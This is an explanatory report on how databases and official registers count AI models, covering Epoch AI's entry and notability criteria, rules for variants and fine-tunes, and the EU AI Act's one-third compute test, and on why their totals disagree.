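# Counting notable AI models: how release databases are compiled and why their totals disagree

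## What is being counted when someone counts AI models?

A count of AI models is a tally of the trained models that developers have released, usually within one calendar year and sometimes since records began. Research groups, universities and government offices publish these tallies, and officials and journalists cite them as a sign of how fast the field is moving or which country leads it. Totals for the same year can differ widely. One chapter of the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual statistical survey, gives a total of 149 foundation models for 2023 and separate counts of notable models by sector that add up to 89. The foundation model total is larger even though the chapter describes foundation models as exceptionally large models trained on massive datasets, which sounds like the narrower group. The figures differ because they come from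 two databases with different maintainers and different rules for inclusion, not because either is wrong.

### Models, systems and training

For counting purposes, a model is a set of numbers called parameters. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths, called weights, whenever the output is wrong. The parameters are these weights and a few similar learned values.

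A system is what a developer builds around a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. A product may contain several models and share them with other products, so the number of AI products on the market is a poor guide to the number of models.

The boundary is less settled than that example suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, and 43 of an AI model or a related term. Definitions of a model often refer back to the system. For example, the *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines a model as "a component of an information system". Sun and colleagues propose that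 a model consists of trained parameters plus architecture (the layout of the network), and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

Specialists also confuse models with systems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the original definition of a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Stanford's list of foundation models, gives ChatGPT as an example of a foundation model. The AI Index takes its foundation-model figures from that list but uses ChatGPT as its example of a system.

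Pre-training, the most expensive stage of training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model, including through fine-tuning, which is further training on more specific data. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at some point during training, and they often train one design in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters. Meta's Llama 2, announced in July 2023, was a collection of language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, along with versions fine-tuned for dialogue. Whether that announcement counts as one model or several depends on who compiles the list.

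A model can count as released even if the public cannot use it. Open-weight models are those whose weights the developer publishes for download. Other models run only on the developer's machines, and outsiders use them through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Some models, such as Google's PaLM-E, stay inside the company. The AI Index's list of foundation models released in 2023 includes 28 that only their developers could access.

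Counters also sort models by the effort that went into them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total, unlike FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps the database behind the notable-model figures, shows two ways of estimating it for the largest Llama 2 model. One multiplies the parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by 6, roughly the number of operations that training spends on each parameter for each token:

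6 × (70 × 10^9 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The other estimate starts from the hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for this model; at about 312 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within a tenth, which is unusually close because few developers publish so much detail. For comparison, the AI Index puts AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, at about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25, roughly a hundred million times as much.

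The terms "benchmark" and "state of the art" also recur in the rules for admitting models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A model is state of the art if it was the best at some task when it appeared, so it stays on a list even after a later model beats it.

### Four ways onto a list

On a hand-picked list, someone decides whether each entry belongs. Epoch AI's database is the best-known case. It requires reliable documentation that a model exists, that it learns and that someone trained it. Staff then mark some entries as notable for reasons such as heavy citation or high training cost. The unmarked entries are often models that staff happened to find during other research. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) mentions some they came across while studying algorithmic progress or AI for biology. Ecosystem Graphs is also hand-picked, but it includes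 datasets and applications as well as models. In March 2023 it held 262 "assets", of which 128 were models, 64 were datasets and 70 were applications, so quoting the total as a count of models would have roughly doubled the true figure.

A public repository has no such gatekeeper. Hugging Face, the largest, is a website where people upload models for others to download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 1.86 million models there and arranged them into family trees, with base models at the roots and their descendants on the branches. By 28 February 2026 the number of public model repositories had reached 2,669,509, according to Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, who wanted to know what makes a model popular and first had to clear away most of the site:

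| Repositories remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All public repositories, duplicates removed | 2,669,500 |
| Created before September 2025 | 1,935,844 |
| At least 300 MiB in size | 967,002 |
| At least two "likes" from users | 66,909 |

More than a quarter of the repositories were under six months old. Wu and colleagues set the size limit because repositories without model files tend to be small, so the raw total includes some repositories that contain no model. Among the older repositories that passed the size test, about 7% had two likes. The raw total counts uploads, so it measures how easy uploading is at least as much as AI development.

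Official registers contain what the law obliges companies to declare. China requires providers to file or register generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of the filings for September and October, gives a total of 1,245 filed services. Local offices keep a separate tally of another 955 applications and functions that call an already filed model through an API or by other means. Both tallies count what is offered to users, so a company that builds three services on one model could appear three times, and a model that never reaches the Chinese public need not appear at all.

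The remaining kind of list includes models above a numerical threshold, nearly always of training compute. Epoch AI labels models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as large-scale, and the largest version of Llama 2 used about eight times that much. Applying a threshold takes less subjective judgement than deciding which models are important, but someone still has to find the models and estimate their compute. In late November 2026, Epoch AI had a training-compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models.

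Thresholds can also move. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. Fixed and moving thresholds can produce different trends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that, through 2028, the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute will stay at around 15 a year.

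These kinds overlap. The EU's AI Act, for example, combines a register with a threshold. Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches the compute threshold or shows high-impact capabilities. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, and the Commission may designate other models on its own initiative. The Commission must publish the resulting list.

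### Five choices behind a total

To turn any of these lists into a number, the counter has to settle five things.

1. The unit, or what counts as one model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share one underlying model under different safety constraints and access rules, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes, so a list of names has two entries where a list of base models has one.
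2. The admission rule. Epoch AI's database yields 3,731 models if everything in it qualifies and 1,128 if only the notable ones do.
3. The search for candidates. Epoch AI runs an automated web search every week and staff add models by hand, whereas the AI Index warns that Ecosystem Graphs may miss models from countries such as South Korea and China.
4. The date. The AI Index copied Epoch AI's data on 1 January 2024, and since Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models, some releases from late 2023 had probably not yet gone in.
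5. The attribution to a country or sector. The AI Index credits a notable model to every country in which at least one of its authors has an institution, with the result that the ten leading countries' counts for 2023 add up to 109, for 89 models.

Whoever compiles a count must also decide whether it covers one period or everything up to a certain date, a choice readers easily miss. The AI Index gives both figures for foundation models, listing 18 from Google for 2023 and 40 since 2019. The difference is also large in China's register. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025 and 748 in total by the end of that year. Subtraction then gives the total at the end of 2024 and, using the regulator's total for October 2026, the number added in 2026 up to that point, provided that no services were removed from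 the register in between.

| Period | New filings | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

The register's running total rose by two thirds in the first ten months of 2026. New filings rose by one third, from about 37 a month to about 50. An article about a boom could cite either figure. A running total keeps climbing even when new filings slow down, so a slowdown appears only as a gentler slope.

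Running totals from different dates are also hard to compare. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's registered models at over 200, or 30% of the national total. In August, TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) gave a similar figure for Shanghai. Because the two figures are seven months apart, they don't show that Shanghai had caught up with Beijing. The units also differ, since Beijing's announcement refers to "large models" while the national regulator counts services.

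### Who uses the counts

Beijing's announcement is typical of how governments use these figures, as evidence of rank, and the trade press reports each new batch of models in China much as it would a sales figure. Writers on the history of the field also use the databases, and Epoch AI lists Our World in Data, a statistics website, among the users of its data. Forecasters project the counts forward, often with regulators in mind. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates how many models will cross thresholds like the EU's so that the authorities can plan for enough staff and expertise to monitor them. Each additional model above the threshold gives the Commission another notification to examine and possibly a provider's objections to answer, so its workload depends partly on whether a fine-tuned version of a listed model counts as a new model.

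## How does Epoch AI decide that a model is notable?

Epoch AI's database began as data for a study of training compute, not as a count of releases. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how fast training compute had grown since the 1950s, which required a sample of important models and an estimate of the compute used to train each one. They collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to early 2022, three times as many as earlier datasets held. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards.

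A sample can be good enough for estimating a growth rate and still be a poor basis for a count. Sevilla and colleagues considered the effect of adding more of the less-cited papers, which tend to report cheaper experiments. If the additions were spread evenly over the decades, they would shift the trend line without changing its slope, but each one would increase a count. They also called their notability criteria "fairly subjective" and warned that the sample favoured academic publications, papers in English, and models that were large and recent. The AI Index's yearly figures for notable models come from a much larger dataset that grew out of that sample.

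The database documented 796 notable models by May 2024, when *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) drew on it. In July 2025 Epoch AI widened its documentation from notable models to every model on record, and it now quotes totals for all of them. It reported 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 by late November. Most of these are not marked as notable, so the totals are not comparable with the original 123. The database held 1,128 notable models in late November, about nine times the original sample. Our World in Data, which uses the same database, gave 1,102 at the start of December. It processes the data before publishing them, which may explain the difference of 26.

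### Finding candidates

Epoch AI runs a weekly automated search for new releases using Google's Search API. Staff add models they find by following news coverage, announcements from the main AI companies and benchmark results. To find older models, Epoch AI has gone through literature reviews, histories of the field, highly cited conference papers, datasets compiled by others, and the bibliographies of notable papers.

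Anyone can also suggest a model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, describes the process at the time. Outsiders filled in a public form, and the database manager reviewed each submission before it went in. An entry needed only a name and a publication date to be complete. The reviewer checked whether the model's size and compute looked plausible compared with those of its peers, but did not redo the calculations. The public view of notable systems excluded unreviewed entries and entries with known mistakes. There was also a bounty for finding models missing from the database.

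The guide's acknowledgements include Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs and Hugging Face as places where staff had found models. The lists are therefore not independent, and a model may appear in two of them only because one list's compilers copied it from the other.

Epoch AI aims to add the best-known releases, such as GPT-4, within days, but obscure ones can take months. The database grew by 186 models between 13 June and late November 2026, or about eight a week. Some were probably older models that staff had only just found.

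### Three tests for entry

To get into the database, a model must have reliable documentation showing that it exists and is relevant to machine learning. It must also include a learning component and have actually been trained. A chess program with hand-written rules would be excluded because it does not learn, and so would a purely theoretical description, because nobody trained anything.

None of these tests concerns a model's size, its quality or whether the public can use it. A great many uploads on Hugging Face would presumably pass, so Epoch AI's search for models, much more than the tests, keeps the database at a few thousand entries. The total is best read as the number of models Epoch AI has had reason to record.

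The entries are also more varied than the word "model" suggests. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which measured how scientists use foundation models, started from a copy of the database with 2,100 entries. These included optimisation algorithms and model architectures as well as foundation models, so the researchers had to write their own definition to identify the foundation models.

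### Six criteria for notability

Staff then mark some entries as notable. Under the rules that Epoch AI published in its June 2026 documentation, a model needs to meet just one of these criteria:

1. It has more than 5,000 citations.
2. Its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% as much as that of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.
3. It has more than one million monthly active users.
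4. It was the state of the art at some task, usually as shown by a recognised benchmark.
5. It has an equivalent level of historical significance.
6. Staff judge it at least as notable as models that qualify in other ways.

The citation test involves no judgement, but it can be slow. In 2024 a script fetched new citation counts from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, on the first day of each month, so a paper could qualify years after publication without anyone at Epoch AI reconsidering it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that reaching even 1,000 citations "can take years". The test also favours developers who publish papers. A company that announces a model in a blog post gives other researchers no paper to cite, and Epoch AI has citation counts for only 1,484 of its 3,731 models.

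A model can qualify by its training cost on the day of its release, if someone can estimate that cost. The figure covers the hardware and energy for the final training run. It leaves out salaries, which made up 29–49% of the development cost of the models that Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* examined in detail, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Estimating the cost requires knowing which chips the developer used, how many, for how long and at what price. The database has a cost figure for 225 models, or 6% of the total. About half of the notable models lack even a compute estimate, and Our World in Data points out that many of these are the newest leading models, which are the most likely to have been expensive.

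The test of use can also work quickly, but it measures how many people use a system when it is meant to measure how many use a model. If a chatbot has 50 million users and runs on three models, someone has to decide whether all three count as notable.

#### State of the art

The fourth criterion has the most detailed rules. The task at which the model was best must be one "of genuine interest". A record on a recognised benchmark is the standard evidence, and Epoch AI recognises a benchmark that meets any one of three conditions:

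- it has at least 100 citations;
- it has at least ten submissions in total, from at least three research groups;
- a reputable peer-reviewed venue has published a paper in which the benchmark is a key result.

The second condition makes it hard for a company to invent a benchmark, win it and call the result a record. The third gives less protection, because the paper may also cover other things. A team could introduce a model and a benchmark together, rank its own model first and satisfy the rule once a good conference accepted the paper. Staff would then have to rely on their own opinion of whether the task was of genuine interest.

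If a model has no benchmark result, staff may accept other convincing evidence: a comparison on another database, a high-quality study of users' preferences, or a demonstration of what the model can do. The documentation gives the example of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. It was compared with other forecasting models on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark, and staff found the comparison convincing enough to count GraphCast as state of the art.

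This criterion doesn't depend on size, so a small model can meet it by leading in a narrow field, and a large model that doesn't lead in any field has to qualify some other way. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and considered only 156 of them notable.

#### History and discretion

Historical significance covers models that influenced later work without being the best at anything when they appeared. Many early neural networks, for example, performed worse than rival methods but shaped later research. As evidence, staff look for citations in papers on later notable models and discussion in reviews or textbooks. This evidence takes years to accumulate, though an obviously important release can be included sooner. Relying on such citations also makes the list partly self-reinforcing, since a model can qualify by having influenced models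 already on it.

Epoch AI can also use its discretion to include a model that meets none of the other criteria. Its example is a model on the Pareto frontier of cost-efficiency for an important task, meaning that no cheaper model performs as well and no better model costs as little. Such a model might trail others on every benchmark and still matter a great deal to the people who pay for it. These discretionary choices are hard to identify in the data. The database has a field for which criteria each model met, but discretion is not among the five possible values Epoch AI lists for it, so users can't rely on that field to exclude these models and recount.

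### Applying the rules

The documentation includes four worked examples. The first is *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which describes a model that learned to play games. The model qualifies easily because it is well documented, has over 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art in autonomous gameplay.

The next two cases come from the earliest days of neural networks. Epoch AI includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, which has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed and Epoch AI regards it as indisputably significant as one of the first neural learning systems. Epoch AI excludes *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*, despite its historical significance, because it is entirely theoretical and nobody trained a model.

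The fourth, *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, studies how performance changes with scale, so it does not try to set a record. Its models are small, and it has few citations by the standard of the list. The documentation excludes it from the database because it meets none of the notability criteria. Under the current rules, though, a model can be in the database without being notable, and this paper did train models. The exclusion probably dates from before July 2025, when the documentation still covered only notable models.

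GPT-6 Astra, for example, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passes the three entry tests. It cannot realistically have collected 5,000 citations by December, but it does qualify on cost. Our World in Data reports a training compute of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate in the database and more than 1,000 times that of the largest Llama 2 model, which Epoch AI estimates cost $1.1 million to train. At the same price per operation, GPT-6 Astra would have cost over $1.2 billion. The most expensive model for which Epoch AI has published a detailed breakdown is xAI's Grok 4, at $490 million, and 1% of that is $4.9 million. For GPT-6 Astra to have cost less than that, computing would have had to become about 250 times cheaper in three years. Because the model is notable on cost alone, staff don't need to determine how many people use it or which benchmarks it leads.

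If one of OpenAI's rivals released a model of unknown cost, a record score would be the quickest way for it to qualify as notable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's own measure, the highest score so far. Even if staff did not treat the index as a recognised benchmark, they could accept the score as other convincing evidence of notability.

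### How the rules changed

Most of the database was compiled under earlier criteria. Sevilla and colleagues considered only models that advanced the state of the art. A model also had to have over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important technical advance or deployment "in a notable context". They found these criteria hard to assess for models from 2020 onwards, so they relied on their own judgement instead.

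In October 2023, according to the guide's edit history, staff renamed the "Inclusion criteria" field "Notability criteria" and went back through it to look for systems they had failed to mark. The guide has no cost test, but Epoch AI's page *Large-Scale AI Models* mentions high training costs. That page dates from when the notable list had just over 800 entries, the same figure Epoch AI used when it launched its data hub in June 2024, so the cost test probably arrived around then.

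The later change, from 1,000 citations to 5,000, is harder to date. The table shows the rules as they stood in successive documents.

| Document | Citations | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, February 2022 | Over 1,000 | No test |
| Epoch AI's guide, early 2024 | Over 1,000 | No test |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, April 2025 | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million |
| Epoch AI's report on compute thresholds, 30 May 2025 | 1,000 | "Large", no figure |
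| Epoch AI's documentation, 13 June 2026 | Over 5,000 | Over $1 million or 1% of the record |
| Epoch AI's main data page, July 2026 | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million |

The higher bar therefore came in between 30 May 2025 and 13 June 2026. The 1% rule was also introduced in that period or slightly earlier, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a flat $1 million in April 2025. The changelog does not narrow down either date. As of May 2026 it had three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, which record changes such as a new column order and a clearer definition of frontier models, but no change to the citation or cost rule.

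In July 2026, the main data page also still gave the old citation threshold, and it described the criteria twice, once with a cost test and once without. Epoch AI defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute in its overview but as the top five in its description of the database's fields.

Other publications have mostly repeated older or looser versions of Epoch's criteria. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* quoted the 1,000-citation threshold in November 2025, but its data ended in 2024, so it is weak evidence that the threshold still applied. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, using data from 26 November 2026, describes the models as "highly cited" without giving a number, and includes the flat cost test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of the AI Index, lists state-of-the-art advances, historical significance and high citation rates as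 examples of the criteria. That passage does not mention that cost or popularity can also make a model notable.

It is also unclear whether models with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations kept their notable status. If staff removed it from those that met no other criterion, the totals for past years fell. If they left it in place, older models qualified under a lower citation threshold than new ones will. Either way, the higher threshold favours older models, because a paper from 2015 has had more than a decade to reach 5,000 citations and one from 2024 has had about two years.

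### A cost floor that rises with the frontier

The 1% rule takes effect once the most expensive model has cost over $100 million, which happened recently. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg used Epoch AI's estimates to chart the record training cost, which was under $1 million a decade ago. The record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4, in 2023, and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. GPT-4 must therefore have cost less than $100 million, so the floor was still $1 million when it appeared. After Grok 4, the floor was at least $4.9 million.

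Epoch AI puts the training cost of the largest version of Llama 2 at $1,102,561, about a tenth over the old floor, and lists cost among the four reasons why the model is notable. A model released after Grok 4 with the same training cost would fall far short of the current threshold. Llama 2's cost label suggests that "to date" refers to the date of a model's own release and that staff do not remove models as the record rises, although the label may simply predate the rule. A margin of a tenth is also small compared with the likely error, since Epoch AI regards even its "confident" compute estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, and cost estimates usually depend on the same inputs.

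Suppose that five companies each spent $3 million training a model in 2023 and that 20 did so in 2026. By cost alone, the number of notable models would fall from five to zero, even though companies trained four times as many models at that price. Some of the 20 would still qualify on other criteria, as Llama 2 does through its citations, users and historical significance. The models most likely to be left out are competent and moderately expensive but have few users and don't lead in anything.

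A flat $1 million floor distorts the count in the other direction. As budgets grow, more routine projects pass it, so the count partly measures spending. Epoch AI's analysis found that frontier training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, so a model near the record one year could look ordinary three years later. A relative floor is more consistent, because a model must always cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive one. The relative rule suits a count of developers anywhere near the frontier, while a count of million-dollar projects needs the flat one.

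Switching from a fixed minimum to a relative one partway through a series is worse than using either throughout. The rule was effectively a fixed minimum until at least early 2023, but was relative by the time of Grok 4. Before about 2016, the cost test can hardly have admitted any models, since even the most expensive one had cost less than $1 million.

The relative floor also depends on a few uncertain estimates. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost from 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at about $2 an hour. The number of hours came largely from public xAI statements that Epoch AI calls "often vague". If the true number were half as large, the floor would be nearer $2.5 million. A leak or a corrected estimate for a single model can change the floor for every later model.

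### Coverage by period and domain

Epoch AI does not claim to have found every model that meets its criteria. Its own description of coverage, from June 2026, varies by period:

| Period | Epoch AI's assessment | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Quite sparse | Not given | Not given |
| 2010–2018 | Fair | 131 | 152 |
| Since 2018 | Most thorough | 1,801 | 536 |

The database contains 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 since. Staff took the early ones from textbooks and reviews without a systematic search, so coverage is especially sparse for methods outside deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks, which now dominates the field). An early model is usually included because a historian or textbook author had already decided that it mattered, while a recent one may be included because it turned up in a weekly search.

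The database has nearly 14 times as many language models from the later period as from 2010–2018, but only three and a half times as many vision models. Language models became more common, but the search also became more thorough, and these figures cannot separate the two effects. Coverage is probably worse for more specialised domains, such as audio generation, even in recent years, and the newest models of every kind are added with a delay. Models that developers have never disclosed are missing. Epoch AI expects this to affect small models more than the largest, which usually become public. It gives no coverage percentage for any period or domain, so readers cannot scale up a count to allow for missing models.

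## Do fine-tunes, sizes and new versions count as separate models?

A developer that trains one large model usually releases several, including smaller sizes, updated checkpoints and versions adapted for reasoning or programming. If it publishes the weights, outsiders may add thousands of fine-tunes. All of these are variants, meaning releases that share a family or a base model with another release.

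The definition of a model is little help in deciding how many to count. Sun and colleagues propose that a model is a set of trained parameters plus an architecture. Under that definition, any change to the parameters makes a new model, so every checkpoint a developer saves during training counts as a separate model.

Names are also an unreliable guide to what counts as a new model. In May 2025 DeepSeek updated the parameters of its reasoning model R1 but kept the name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI did not announce a new model.

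Compilers therefore need a rule of their own, and Epoch AI alone has used several.

### Epoch AI's rules for families

If a family has several sizes or checkpoints, Epoch AI prefers to include the version that used the most compute. It may add other versions that are notable in their own right.

An older practice had the same effect. In early 2024 the database had a field called "Exclude", which staff typically used when a developer introduced a whole family of models together. Epoch AI explained that staff marked the smaller models to keep one architecture from being over-represented in statistical results. The marked models stayed in the database but did not appear in the public view of notable systems.

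This makes sense for a database that began as a way of measuring growth in training compute. If one developer publishes eight sizes of a design and another publishes one, a trend line through all nine points mostly reflects the first developer's choice of sizes. The drawback is that it omits small models, including some that many people use. The "Exclude" field has also disappeared from the public file. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's detailed profile of the data, listed the main file's columns in March 2026, and "Exclude" was not among them. Anyone who downloads the data now has to identify the smaller siblings without it.

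The current rule is hard to apply to fine-tunes. Epoch AI counts both pre-training and fine-tuning in a model's training compute, so a fine-tune always has a slightly higher total than its base model. Taken literally, the rule would replace each base model with its most heavily fine-tuned descendant. Epoch AI's examples are sizes and checkpoints, so staff probably don't apply the rule to fine-tunes this way.

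Compute is also a poor guide to which of two related models matters more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI's separate estimates, however, put GPT-5 slightly higher, at a "speculative" 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. If a database treated the two as one family and kept only the model with more training compute, an error of a few per cent could change which one it listed.

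The exception for versions that are notable in their own right could let back in much of what the main rule excludes. A small model that serves a popular chatbot's free users could meet the threshold of one million monthly users. An updated flagship can qualify by setting a record, even if the update is only post-training. So a developer that updates its best model every two months instead of once a year can get several notable models from one base model.

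#### Recording the parent

Since November 2023 the database has also had fields for a fine-tune's base model and for the compute used in fine-tuning. Users can therefore exclude all fine-tunes by removing every entry that names a base model, or keep only the substantial ones by setting a minimum for fine-tuning compute.

In practice the fields are mostly empty. Malik counted how many of the main file's 3,237 rows had a value in each:

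| Field | Rows filled in | Share of all rows |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 672 | 21% |
| Fine-tune compute | 259 | 8% |
| Post-training compute | 1 | 0.03% |

At least a fifth of the entries are descendants of another model, and removing them would cut the total from 3,237 to 2,565. The true number of descendants is probably higher, because an empty base-model field can mean that the model has no parent, that the developer has not disclosed one, or that nobody at Epoch AI has filled it in.

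Other features of the file make it hard to count. Malik removed 15 entries with duplicate names, and could match only 906 of the 981 models in the notable file to the main one, which ought to contain them all, possibly because the files spell some names differently. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a mirror of the main file, gives its size as about 21,000 entries, around six times Epoch AI's own figure. Malik found line breaks inside 5,538 cells, so the mirror may have counted lines of text instead of models.

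#### One training run, one model

Epoch AI counted models more strictly in its May 2025 projection of how many will cross compute thresholds. It included only models that involved a distinct training run and ignored post-training. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one model. GPT-4o also counts as one model.

Epoch AI adopted the rule because post-trained variants are potentially numerous and hard to track. The rule also suits a forecast based on the supply of chips and money, because pre-training has historically used most of both. But it leaves out models like R1, which, unlike V3, is a reasoning model. Epoch AI acknowledged that some variants could be significant in their own right. As developers put more of their effort into post-training, the rule will miss more of their work.

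Comparing the report with the AI Index suggests that counting only base models lowers the notable-model total by about a fifth. The report counted 70 notable base models released in 2023, while the AI Index had counted 89 notable models for that year, using a January 2024 copy of the same database. The difference is similar to the share of entries in the whole database that have a named parent. The comparison is rough because the copies are more than a year apart. Epoch AI usually adds models for past years, though, so a full count from May 2025 would probably have been above 89 and the difference larger.

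#### Open families and closed ones

Epoch AI states that its list of models above 10^25 FLOP does not separately count releases built on the same model, such as the variants and fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. This rule works only when it is known which model a release was built on. That is easy to establish for Llama 3.1-405B because Meta publishes its weights and people who fine-tune it usually name it.

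The same list of 33 models has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks that o1 and o3 were "likely built upon a frontier model" at least as capable as GPT-4o. That model could be GPT-4o itself, in which case the list should have 31 entries, or one that OpenAI never released. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for Epoch AI to tell. This way of counting favours developers that disclose less, because they may get an entry for every name they announce instead of one for each model family.

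Epoch AI counts models differently again in its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The index has to describe what people can use, so it does not merge two models just because they share a base model. Epoch AI combines results only for models with the same name and release date, taking the highest score on each benchmark. Different amounts of "thinking" time, or different companies hosting the same weights, do not create new models, but a new dated version does. The index therefore counts the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on different days separately, while the projection counts GPT-4o as one model.

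### The European Union's one-third rule

Regulators must decide what counts as a separate model because obligations apply to each model and its provider. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, and someone who fine-tunes such a model might become a provider too. If every fine-tune counted as a separate model, thousands of small developers would have to document models they had barely changed.

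The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, adopted on 18 July 2025, treat modified models according to the size of the change. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. It then has to document only the modification and the new training data. The Commission calls the threshold high and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

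The legal question is whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is an indicative test for that, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the original compute, the test instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The 10^25 threshold comes from the AI Act, while the Commission chose 10^23 in the guidelines as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The table applies the test to two Meta models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates, and to models of unknown compute.

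| Original model | Original training compute (FLOP) | Modification must exceed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Llama 2, largest version | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | Over 10^25 presumed | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Unknown, without systemic risk | Over 10^23 presumed | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For a modified version of Llama 3.1-405B to count as a new model, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Very few organisations can afford that much computing. If Meta had kept its training details secret and nobody could estimate them, the threshold would have been about a quarter as high. A count of new providers would therefore depend partly on how much the original developers disclose.

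The test also measures the compute used for a modification, although the legal question is about the modification's effect. A fine-tune that uses little compute can remove a model's safeguards or teach it a new skill, while one that uses far more may achieve little. The Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but prefers it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

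#### A different rule for the original developer

The one-third test does not apply to a developer's own updates. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original provider builds on its large pre-training run, including specialised fine-tunes and later versions, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The exception, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), is a new large pre-training run, which produces a new model.

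Clifford Chance notes that the Commission's earlier working documents had applied the one-third threshold to the original provider as well. That explains why a footnote in Epoch AI's projection, published in May 2025 while the guidelines were still in draft, describes the EU as treating any modification above one-third as a distinct model. Epoch AI warned that its own count of training runs might be narrower than such a rule. For a developer's own releases, the final guidelines come close to Epoch AI's unit. Under them, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would also be one model, however much DeepSeek had spent on the post-training.

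The count now depends on who does the post-training. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then post-trains it with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the result is still one model under the guidelines. If a second company did the same post-training on the same weights, there would be two models and two providers.

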